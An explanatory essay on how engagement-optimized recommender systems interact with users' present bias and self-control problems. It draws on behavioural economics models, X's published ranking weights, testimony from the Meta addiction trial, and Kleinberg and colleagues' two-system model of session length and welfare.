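# Engagement optimization and users with self-control problems in recommender systems

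## Present bias, and what a recommender learns from behaviour

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or other items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Platforms mostly train these systems on engagement, meaning measured use of the platform, such as clicks, likes, watch time and session length. This practice relies on an assumption economists call revealed preference, that what people choose shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe this assumption as ubiquitous in the way platforms model their users.

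The assumption fits poorly with people who have trouble with self-control, as most people sometimes do. Someone who means to be asleep by eleven but watches videos until midnight has chosen the extra hour, but whether she wanted it depends on when she is asked. Economists were modelling this gap between what people choose and what they want decades before scrolling feeds existed, and the debate about recommenders now uses much of their vocabulary.

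### A plan that reverses

In standard economic models, people discount the future at a constant rate. A pleasure one day away counts for δ (delta) times what it would count today, a pleasure two days away for δ², and so on. Such a person may be very impatient, but she never drops a plan merely because time has passed, since she weighs Tuesday against Wednesday the same way on Monday as on Tuesday.

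Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, and Rabin and O'Donoghue, in *Doing It Now or Later*, a paper from 1999, study people who lack that steadiness. The usual way to write their preferences adds one number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. Seen from time t, a stream of good and bad experiences u is worth

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …]

β shrinks everything that is not happening right now, by the same factor however far off it is. With β = 1 the formula collapses into the standard one. With β = 0.5 the whole future counts half. Present bias means having a β below 1.

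Suppose an extra hour of video at 11 pm gives a user 6 units of enjoyment immediately and 10 units of discomfort the next day, from tiredness and a bad morning. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. At noon, the enjoyment and the discomfort are both in the future, so β halves both, and the hour is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. She plans to go to bed. At 11 pm, the enjoyment is immediate and counts in full, while the discomfort still counts half, so the hour is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, and she watches. She changes her mind only because time has passed, without learning anything new about the videos or the next day.

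The same thing will happen with any hour that brings her between 5 and 10 units. She would turn down an hour worth less than 5 even at eleven, and she would have wanted an hour worth more than 10 at noon as well. So present bias harms her when the temptation is moderate, and the range of harmful temptations widens as β gets smaller.

### Naive and sophisticated users

What she does about this depends on whether she expects it. A naive user believes at noon that she will go to bed as planned, while a sophisticated user knows that at eleven she will want to stay up, and plans for it. Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, treats a person's successive selves as players in a game. Each self makes the best choice given what she wants now and what she expects later selves to do, but a naive player is wrong about what they will do. Later work adds partly naive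 people, who expect to lapse but underestimate how badly. Most real users are probably partly naive.

A sophisticated user foresees that her preferences will reverse, which gives her a reason to restrict her own later choices. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* makes this argument about saving. An asset that takes a period to sell protects savings from impulse spending, because a person who wants the money today cannot get it until tomorrow. Houses and savings bonds are examples, since they yield their benefits slowly and are hard to cash in. Economists call such a restriction a commitment device, and a screen-time limit that the user sets at noon is another. By the arithmetic above, she would give up as much as 2 units at noon to make the 11 pm hour unavailable, whereas a naive user with the same β would give up nothing, since she expects to be asleep.

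Rabin and O'Donoghue show that sophistication is not always better, with an example about Saturday films that the web essay *Getting Rational Now or Later* retells. A cinema is showing a mediocre film this week, a good one next week, a great one the week after and the best in week four. A report is due within the four weeks, and writing it means missing one film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half. Every Saturday the naive person compares missing tonight's film, at full value, with missing next week's, at half. She puts the report off three times (3 against 2.5, 5 against 4, 8 against 6.5) and misses the best film. The sophisticated person sees that if she waits past week two, she will end up writing the report in week four, so she writes it in week two.

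Now suppose she has a ticket for exactly one of the four films. The naive person waits until week three, then takes 8 now over half of 13. The sophisticated person knows she would give in in week three, so in week two she would take 5 over half of 8. Knowing that too, she uses the ticket in week one on the worst film, for 3, even though her reasoning is correct at every step. Rabin and O'Donoghue found that, in general, awareness reduces procrastination over things that are unpleasant now but makes people act too early on things that are pleasant now, as videos are. A feed differs from a single ticket, and a user who can set a limit avoids this problem, but knowing about one's weakness does not by itself fix it.

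### Two selves, and temptation as a cost

Other models divide a person into two selves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) traces this approach to work by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin in 1981, in which a forward-looking self cares about long-term benefits, while a myopic self wants immediate gratification and has more influence over what the person does. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 model is a later relative. In these models, the forward-looking self can often restrain the impulse through rules or effort, but effort is taxing, so the impulse sometimes wins. Whereas the β and δ model has one person weighing the same things differently at different times, two-self models keep each self's aims fixed and change which self is in control. This suits the study of feeds well, because control can shift from one post to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues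 model platform users this way, with an impulsive system and a reflective one that looks ahead.

They also treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Much of the debate follows them and judges users by reflective welfare, meaning how well off the user is according to her planning side. Data cannot settle which side's preferences should count. A person who says the midnight videos were the best part of a rotten day is not obviously mistaken.

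Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 approach requires neither a reversal nor a second self. As Anwar and colleagues summarise it, temptation is an attribute of an option, separate from its intrinsic value. In the standard formulation, an option x has a value u(x) and a pull v(x), and the value of a menu of options is the largest available u + v minus the largest available v. Suppose going to bed has a value and a pull of 0, while the hour of video has a value of −4 (the 6 minus the 10) and a pull of 3. With the app on her phone, u + v is 0 for bed and −1 for the video, so she goes to bed. But the menu is worth 0 − 3 = −3 to her, compared with 0 for an evening with the phone locked away. Having the app available makes her evening worse even though she resists it, and the platform's logs would show no session that night. If the pull rises to 5, she watches, because −4 + 5 is greater than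 0.

### From behaviour to a ranked feed

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the textbook recommender. A function f assigns a number to every pair of user and item, and the system recommends the items with the highest numbers for each user. The field calls f a utility function, a term from economics that was reasonable for early systems. GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, predicted how a reader would rate an item from the ratings of like-minded readers. Researchers now work more with implicit feedback, where the data hold a 1 if somebody viewed or bought the item and a blank if not. Castells and Jannach caution that a purchase need not mean the buyer liked the item, and that behaviour can be noisier than ratings.

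Present bias is a bigger worry than noise. Random error averages out with enough data, which platforms have, but present bias consistently pushes choices in the same direction, so more data doesn't remove it.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to serve as a working example. According to X's notes to the code, its default feed, "For You", draws on two main sources. A component called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and one called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform for posts by strangers. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the much fuller release of 13 August 2026, Antipov (2026) adds that Phoenix narrows millions of candidates to a small set, and that filters remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

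Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates how likely the user is to respond to each surviving post in various ways, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, opening the picture, following the author, copying the link, muting the author or reporting the post. It bases these estimates on her own record, which in January 2026 covered the last 128 posts she had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. X then multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Antipov lists these weights for August, except the one for viewing time, which comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the same code.

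| Predicted reaction | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the post's running totals of likes and reports. Some readers claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would barely affect the ranking without a very large weight.

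Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an explainer has an 8% chance of a like from this user, a 0.2% chance of a reply, a 0.05% chance of "not interested", and 40 seconds of expected viewing. Its score is 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.02 + 0.16, or about 0.19. A post about a quarrel between two celebrities has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of "not interested", and 15 seconds of expected viewing. Its score is 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.04 + 0.06, or about 0.24, so it ranks higher in the feed, because the user is more likely to reply to it. If X had weighted replies at 1, the explainer would have scored about 0.18 and the quarrel about 0.08.

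X then lowers the totals for an author's second and third posts in the same feed, multiplies the totals for strangers' posts by 0.75, and reorders the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike.

Engineers on large platforms commonly choose ranking weights with A/B tests. They show a changed version to a random group of users, compare the group's behaviour with everybody else's, and keep the change if the target number goes up, so the choice of target matters a great deal. Some of X's published parameters differ by experimental group, according to Antipov. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 Musk, X's owner, announced a new ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post. He also posted a chart of one number he watches, "daily user active seconds". The same article points out that an outrageous claim may hold attention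 just as well as a useful explanation.

The weights keep changing. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets in the 2023 release. By August 2026 it counted as much as five. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of a later release, the commentator Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, then −52.272, then −53.07, then −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly ten per cent, which looks like someone adjusting the weight and watching a metric, though that is a guess. X did not release the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule-breaking, as Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that the public code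 is the code that runs.

### Which self made the choice

When the user watches for an extra hour at 11 pm, the recommender records an hour of viewing, raises its estimate of her appetite for late videos, and adjusts the next day's feed to match. It has no record of her plan at noon to go to bed on time, because people don't click on anything when they make such a plan.

A second user has no present bias (β = 1), and the late hour costs him only 5 the next day. For him the hour is worth 6 − 5 = +1 at both noon and 11 pm. At 11 pm he makes the same choice as she does, by the same margin. Revealed preference is accurate for him but not for her, since by her own noon reckoning, before β halves everything, the hour leaves her 4 units worse off. Recording more 11 pm choices will not distinguish the two users, but evidence from another moment could, such as a limit she set in advance or her opinion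 the next morning.

Some of the signals X measures already lean towards deliberate choice. Pressing "not interested" takes a little thought, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula, while saying that more explicit controls would be far better. But the weighted sum treats a second of viewing the same whether the user watched on impulse or by deliberate choice.

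Users' choices could come from either the impulsive system or the reflective one, and views differ on what a platform may conclude from them. One view is that engagement is still good enough evidence of what people want that overriding it would do more harm than trusting it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that engagement can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, much as a party host may do guests no favour by refilling a bowl of potato chips because they emptied it. Others would still measure behaviour but over a longer period, checking whether people come back after weeks or months. Anwar and colleagues are among those who would combine behaviour with what users say in ratings or surveys. Some would leave the feed alone and give users better means to restrain themselves, while others think none of this will achieve much without changes to the market in which platforms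 compete, or to design features such as autoplay. Several of these views can be true together. How much each matters depends on facts that the models leave open, above all how often the impulsive system makes the choice and how aware users are of it.

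## The case for treating engagement as what users want

Anyone who wants a recommender to follow something other than engagement has to identify a better source of information about what users want. A platform records every view, skip and return at almost no cost, while a survey reaches a small share of users and asks each of them about a few items. People also describe themselves favorably. A man who says he wants documentaries but watches cooking clips every night may be describing the person he would like to be. He has little reason to fake half an hour of viewing because it uses up his time, whereas ticking a survey box takes almost no time.

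Most researchers who evaluate recommenders treat engagement as a measure of what users want. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe the dominant approach as treating behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. They object that people give in to temptation and fall into habits, and that a system that learns from such choices may amplify them. Defenders of engagement can grant that a single click is weak evidence. When someone opens a misleading headline and leaves after three seconds, the quick exit is also evidence of disappointment, and over thousands of choices the platform learns what they go back to.

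### Users can leave

In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued to a Los Angeles jury that users who have a bad experience leave. He was testifying in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who says Instagram and YouTube addicted her as a child. He called it a misconception that Meta profits from holding people's attention even when it harms them. If people are having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" According to WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), he added that people who don't feel safe in a community eventually join another. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, had told the jury a week earlier that profitable decisions that are bad for people's well-being hurt the company in the long run, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to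 protect kids online*.

Executives defending a lawsuit have every reason to say this, but the argument doesn't depend on their sincerity. A company that hopes to earn money for decades needs users to come back, and users who feel cheated by one feed can quickly install another.

Zuckerberg also called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable and said he had stopped giving teams goals for it, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg said his basic assumption was that people do more of what is valuable to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said this "can be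 true" but he didn't think it applied here.

That concession matters more than the dispute about goals. Even if people always use valuable things more, the things they use more may not be valuable. Inferring value from use also requires assuming that little use has other causes. According to WYSU, a 2020 Meta document that Lanier produced showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps. If returning is a sign of value, the apps were more valuable to children too young to hold an account than to older users. Defenders would presumably say that their argument is about adults.

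Users leaving also corrects some faults better than others. Abusive replies and too many adverts annoy people while they are using the app. The woman who watches videos until midnight is not annoyed at 11 pm. She feels the harm the next day, and to leave she would have to blame the app for her bad morning and delete it before evening. In *Momentum is growing worldwide to make social media less addictive*, Cenite similarly objects that engagement measures time on the platform, not satisfaction. Kelly Stonelake, who worked with Meta for nearly 15 years and has since sued it, told Tech Policy Press in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* that time spent, and so advertising revenue, drives the business whatever its executives call their priorities. The jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded the plaintiff, Kaley, US$6 million. However, she started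 on YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, so the verdict is weak evidence about typical adults.

### Habit as a consistent plan

Heavy and growing use may not be strong evidence against the exit argument. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) claim that even strong addictions usually result from people looking ahead and carrying out a consistent plan. They include addictions to music and television as well as alcohol and cigarettes.

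In their model, a person's enjoyment depends on how much she consumes now, c, and on a stock S that her past consumption has built up. Leaving aside anything she spends on changing the stock directly, it grows as she consumes and fades at a rate d:

change in S = c − d × S

For a feed, the stock S might stand for the accounts a user follows, the running jokes she understands and her habit of reaching for her phone. An addiction is harmful if a larger stock makes her later life worse, and beneficial if it makes her later life better. Becker and Murphy count jogging and religion as beneficial addictions. A rational user includes the later harm in the "full price" of each session, and for a free feed that harm is nearly all of the price.

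A larger stock makes the next session more attractive, but with a harmful good it also raises the full price, because the harm mounts. If the first effect is bigger, consuming more today leads her to consume more tomorrow, which is how Becker and Murphy define addiction. When utility is quadratic, the condition is

(σ + 2d) × a > b

where a is how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of a bit more use, b is how steeply the harm mounts, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which she discounts the future. Take invented values of 0.2 for d, 1 for a and 0.48 for b. Someone with σ = 0.1 gets 0.5 on the left, so her habit feeds itself. Someone more patient, with σ = 0.05, gets 0.45, and his doesn't. Neither of them ever reverses a plan, since both discount at a constant rate.

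When a habit is strong enough, a person slightly below a tipping point drifts towards giving up, while a person slightly above it consumes more and more. A divorce or a lost job can push someone above it. Becker and Murphy conclude that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still if somebody stopped them. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way whose benefits outweigh the difficulty of changing.

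On this view, a woman who scrolls for three hours a night, spends more time on it each month, and complains about it may still be doing what she would have chosen earlier in the day. Her habit alone does not prove that she is making a mistake.

Becker and Murphy's evidence comes mostly from smoking. Cigarette consumption per head in the United States fell by 34 per cent in the 11 years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, which is hard to explain if most smokers ignored the future. Economists later tested the model by asking whether people smoke less when they expect higher prices. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the earlier results were very fragile, but a new test found that consumption dropped after states enacted tax rises and before the rises took effect.

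People with present bias can also look ahead. The sophisticated user of the previous section does, and she plans around her own lapses. Whether people restrict themselves is a better way to separate the two accounts. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with theories in which one personality makes commitments to weaken another. In their model, present and future behaviour belong to one plan, so a person gains nothing by blocking her own later choices. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones, which is a reason not to extend the argument to teenagers.

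### Which self counts

*Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that if addiction is rational, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm users do to other people. Present bias seems to justify more regulation, because users also harm themselves. Opponents reply that this is paternalism, because somebody has to decide that the plan a user makes at noon is what she really wants and that what she does at eleven that night is a mistake. But the plan may be a poor guide if she made it out of guilt, to please someone else, or without knowing what sort of day she would have. A company that overrides users' choices also has to guess what millions of people would want on reflection, and they have no easy way to correct its guesses.

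Even someone who sides with the noon self has to consider how a restriction affects other users. The late hour of video looked identical in the data for the two users described earlier, but it left her 4 units worse off and left him, with no present bias, 1 unit better off. If the platform stops offering late videos to both, she gains 4 and he loses 1. Across many users, the change does more good than harm only if people like her are more than a fifth of the total. The numbers are invented, but they show why the objection to removing late videos is strong if lapses are rare and weaker if they are common. Even if the change does more good than harm overall, he can still object that he never agreed to give anything up for her.

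Zuckerberg called removing beauty filters "paternalistic", WYSU reports, although experts hired by Meta had affirmed that the filters contributed to body-image problems among girls. Meta let people keep using the filters but stopped recommending them. This compromise weakens the charge of paternalism when it is aimed at recommenders, because a platform can stop recommending something without taking it away.

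Meta was already deciding what to show people. A ranked feed has no neutral setting, since somebody has to choose how much each predicted reaction counts. Users can still look for something the feed doesn't recommend, so the charge of paternalism is stronger against bans than against changes in ranking. It is weakest against limits that users set for themselves.

### What people would have to be paid

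Defenders of engagement also have evidence that people value these services highly. Economists measure the benefit of a purchase by consumer surplus, the most a person would pay minus what she does pay. For free services, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked how much people would need to be paid to go without. They offered a representative sample of American Facebook users a choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in exchange for a stated sum from $1 to $1,000. To encourage truthful answers, they carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid at the end of the month after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error are wide enough that the drop may be due to chance.

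People who spent more time on Facebook wanted more money to leave it, as one would expect if time tracks value. Comparing different services gives weaker support for treating engagement as what users want. In a larger survey, with no real money at stake, the median American in 2017 wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $3,648 to go without maps and $322 to go without social media. The amount for maps was eleven times the amount for social media, but few people can be spending eleven times as long on maps. Some of the gap reflects people who need maps or search for work. Even so, an hour on one service is clearly not worth the same as an hour on another, and a platform that maximizes hours ignores the difference.

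Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, repeated the exercise with 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries, offering between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month. About 81 per cent refused $5 and 24 per cent refused $100. The median valuation was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The researchers also asked people to rank services against each other, and from this estimated that ten popular services were worth $2.52 trillion a year, about 6 per cent of the countries' combined output. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and five of the eight researchers worked at Meta during the study.

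How to interpret these sums for a present-biased user depends on whether she knows about her bias. Suppose that each evening she has an early session worth 1 unit with no after-effects, followed by the late hour that leaves her 4 units worse off. At noon, she is asked how much she would have to be paid to give up the app for a month. The thirty evenings and the payment are all in the future, so β shrinks them equally and drops out of the comparison. If she is sophisticated, she counts both sessions, values a month of use at 30 × (1 − 4) = −90, and would give up the app without payment. If she is naive, she expects to stop after the early session every night, so she values a month of use at +30 and demands payment to give up an app that makes her 90 units worse off.

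So four users in five refusing $5 is good evidence against the idea that most people know Facebook is bad for them, but it doesn't rule out that many are wrong about how they will use it. The auctions in *How much is social media worth?*, where people bid the sum they would need to stop using Facebook, have the same limitation. People may also ask for more because breaking a habit is uncomfortable, or because they would be the only one of their friends to leave. Experiments that pay people to stay off Facebook and then ask them how it went can test some of this.

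### Taking the ranking away

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov used a large randomized experiment at an online retailer that showed some customers a personalized ranking and others the same list of bestsellers. Customers with personalized rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search to estimate what the retailer's algorithm was optimizing for and how much customers gained. They found that the algorithm put some weight on profit but still left customers substantially better off. They suggest that retailers may have reason to serve customers well to keep them. In slides on hotel bookings, Kaye also estimates that personalization raises consumer surplus, as long as hotels don't change their prices in response.

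Estimates like these treat each purchase as a sign of what the buyer values, so an impulse purchase the buyer later regrets still counts as a gain. Shoppers have some protection because they have to pay and can often return the goods. Feeds are free and offer the next item immediately, and users can't get back the time they spend. Findings from shops may therefore not apply to feeds.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test on feeds themselves. During the 2020 American election, it moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change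 significantly over three months.

Defenders of engagement take the fall in time as evidence that ranking gives people more of what they want, but time would also fall if ranking had been keeping people on the feed with posts they couldn't put down. Data on satisfaction could help separate these explanations, but the study's main results concern time, exposure and attitudes. Lower satisfaction with the newest-first feed would strongly support the defenders, whereas equal satisfaction with less time spent would mean that the extra time under ranking did users little good.

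### What ought to be true if engagement is a good guide

If engagement mostly reflects what users want, few users should ask for limits on their own use, and fewer should pay for them. Heavy demand for limits would count against this view, but light demand would leave the question open, because naive users, who don't recognize their self-control problems, don't ask for limits either.

The same person should also be more satisfied after using a platform more, including the next morning, when any effects of staying up late have set in. Comparing heavy users with light users is not enough to test this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The next section uses a two-system model to explain when satisfaction rises with use.

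Finally, according to the argument from exit, people should leave a feed when its quality falls. This is plausible if the feed becomes dull, but harder to believe if it becomes worse and more compelling at the same time. If such a feed kept its users, that would be hard to explain with this argument.

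## A two-system model in which longer sessions can mean less welfare

In a 2024 paper in *Management Science*, Kleinberg and colleagues model when people are better off for using a platform more. The platform in their model aims to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay. It therefore treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users, and any harm it does comes from misreading them.

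### How a visit unfolds

A user opens a feed and goes through it one item at a time. Four numbers describe her visit:

- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item catches her impulsive system. When one does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- Span, q, is the probability, after each item, that her reflective system still wants more.
- Value, v, is what an item is worth on average to her reflective system while it still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing.
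- The outside option, W, is what she would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.

The impulsive system always acts first. If an item doesn't appeal to it, the reflective system decides whether the user stays. The reflective system also decides whether she opens the app. In both decisions, it takes into account the later items that will keep her there against its judgement.

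Her visit consists of a part she wants and an overrun. The wanted part ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or five items if q is 0.8. Each item gives her v and takes time worth W, so she gains (v − W)/(1 − q) on average from this part. Impulses do no harm during it because she would have kept going anyway.

Once she has had enough, she can leave only after an item that fails to catch her. The last item she wanted catches her with probability p, the next one catches her with the same probability, and so on. The overrun therefore lasts p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts together gives

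expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If her expected utility is negative, she stays away and both numbers are zero. Suppose her time elsewhere is worth W = 1, an item is worth v = 3, and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Overrun (items) | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
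| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | she stays away | 0 | 0 |

Since v and q don't change, the feed is worth 5 × 3 = 15 to her on each visit. Each item she views lowers her utility by 1, so her utility is 15 minus the number of items in the session. Each item that moreishness adds to the session therefore reduces her welfare by 1.

### Cold turkey

A platform that raised p step by step would see the user's sessions grow from 5 items to 15, take this for success, and then lose her. Session length would give no warning, because sessions are longest just before she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call her sudden departure going "cold turkey", and compare it to a heavy user announcing one day that she is deleting her account. They prove that if p is the only thing that varies, the p that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, whatever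 numbers are chosen. This is because as long as a visit is worth anything to her, the platform can raise p a little further and she will still come.

The abruptness comes partly from the assumption that her appetite ends all at once. In a variant of the model, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first is worth 3 and each later one 80 per cent of its predecessor, she would choose to see five items when p is 0 or 0.5, three when p is 0.8 and one when p is 0.9. She still gives up the feed when p exceeds 10/11, but before that she plans shorter visits as p rises. Her average session gets longer as p rises, drops each time she cuts an item from her plan, and then gets longer again. This seems closer to how people behave, and a platform that looked for such drops would have some warning before she quit.

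### When moreish content is also better

A funny presenter can make a science video both harder to switch off and more worth watching, but in the model so far, moreishness has only done harm. To allow for both effects, suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, with q still 0.8 and W still 1.

Utility is now 10 + 5p − p/(1 − p). It rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of about 11.5 near p = 0.55, where the average session is 6.2 items long. After that, utility falls because the loss from the overrun grows faster than the gain from better items. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 items and gets no net utility from the visit. A platform that raises p to increase engagement therefore helps her up to the peak and harms her beyond it.

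The best level of moreishness here is well above zero, so banning moreish items would leave her worse off. This depends on how much better the moreish items are. With these values of q and W, the best p is zero unless v rises by more than 0.2 for each unit of p.

### What a platform can choose from

A platform can't set p, q or v directly. It controls features such as topic, length and editing style, and each combination of features produces values of p, q and v that the platform never sees. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of all combinations of p, q and v that a platform's content can produce the content manifold, after the mathematical term for a curve or surface. On one such curve, p varies while v stays at 3 and q at 0.8. Another is described by v = 3 + p. A platform that runs A/B tests and keeps whatever lengthens sessions moves along its manifold to the point where sessions are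 longest, without knowing the manifold's shape.

They compare some manifolds to junk food and others to salad. Changing a salad so that people eat more of it would probably make it better, but doing the same with junk food might make it harder to stop eating. Unlike a restaurant, a platform may not know which kind it is offering.

Platforms can also mix genres. If a feed draws items at random from several sources, its p, q and v are weighted averages of the sources' values. Suppose half the items are quiz clips with p = 0.9 and half are science videos with p = 0.1, with the same v and q. The feed then has p = 0.5 and an average overrun of 1 item, compared with 9 for quiz clips alone and about 0.1 for science videos alone. Because p/(1 − p) rises steeply as p approaches 1, adding a modest amount of less moreish content to a very moreish feed greatly reduces the overrun.

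### Two reasons why the longest session may not be the best

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that keeps a user longest isn't the best content for her, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a greater span and a lower value. Session length depends only on moreishness (p) and span (q), so a longer session with no higher p needs a higher q. The part of the session she wants is then longer and she overruns no more, so she can be worse off only if each item is worth less to her.

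Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a person looking for a tutorial. Suppose a clear video worth 6 answers her question, so q is 0. She watches one item and gains 6 − 1 = 5. If she instead gets a series of muddled videos worth 2 each, with q at 0.75, she watches four items and gains 4 × (2 − 1) = 4. A platform that maximizes engagement would choose the muddled series. Since p is 0 in both cases, impulse plays no part, so engagement can be a misleading measure even for a user with perfect self-control.

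The same reasoning shows when engagement is a safe guide. If nothing on the platform is very moreish, and everything is worth about the same per item, neither cause has much room to operate. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the damage. If no content has a p above α, and every v lies within β of some typical value v₀, then choosing the longest sessions costs the user at most

2β × (session length at the user's best point) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

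Suppose v₀ = 3 and the user's best point has sessions of five items and a utility of about 10. If α and β are both 0.05, she loses at most 0.66. If α is 0.5, she may lose as much as 3.55, and if it is 0.9, the limit exceeds 10 and so guarantees nothing. A library of lectures might meet both conditions. A short-video app probably fails the equal-value condition, because its clips vary widely in quality and subject, even if it meets the moreishness condition.

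### What session length hides and surveys can show

Suppose a platform starts with v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0, and a change to its ranking doubles the average session from 5 items to 10. If the change raised q to 0.9, her utility rose from 10 to 20. If it raised p to 5/6, her utility fell from 10 to 5. The average session is 10 items in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length which change occurred. Regulators have a similar difficulty with product design. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group, describes distinguishing addictive features from simply engaging ones as a key challenge.

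Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys. Survey answers are too scarce to rank everything by, but a platform may need only enough of them to learn what kind of content it has. The simplest check is whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. A more detailed check is to ask people how they feel after a visit and plot their answers against its length.

The result depends mainly on whether p or q is larger. If q is larger, a long session is usually long because the user's appetite lasted, and beyond some length satisfaction rises with each further item. If p is larger, a long session is usually long because the user couldn't get away, and beyond some length satisfaction falls. If they are equal, about half of any session is overrun, so satisfaction rises with length only if an item is worth more than twice the time it takes (v > 2W). Satisfaction rises from the first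 item if q is larger than p and v is above 2W, and falls from the first item if p is larger than q and v is below 2W.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8 as before, the formula in their proof gives these average utilities for sessions of a given length:

| Session length (items) | Utility if p = 0.5 | Utility if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 35.0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 55.0 | −5.7 |

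In the more moreish feed, satisfaction peaks at nine items and turns negative at a little over twenty. A platform that found this pattern could conclude that its content is good but hard to leave, and help people stop sooner.

Real survey data would be messier because people differ, whereas the theorem assumes that all sessions come from the same p and q. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some people find nuts a problem and others don't. If enthusiasts with a high q account for most long sessions, satisfaction may rise with session length across the whole user base even though it falls for everyone else. Comparing each person's long sessions with their own short ones would help, as would asking about satisfaction again the next morning.

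Platforms can also ask people how much time they meant to spend. In the model, the overrun is the gap between intended and actual time, so a user who wanted five items and watched fourteen has an overrun of 9 and a p of 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimizing the overrun. It is zero for someone who never visits, and when moreish items are also better, as with v = 3 + p, the user is best off with some overrun.

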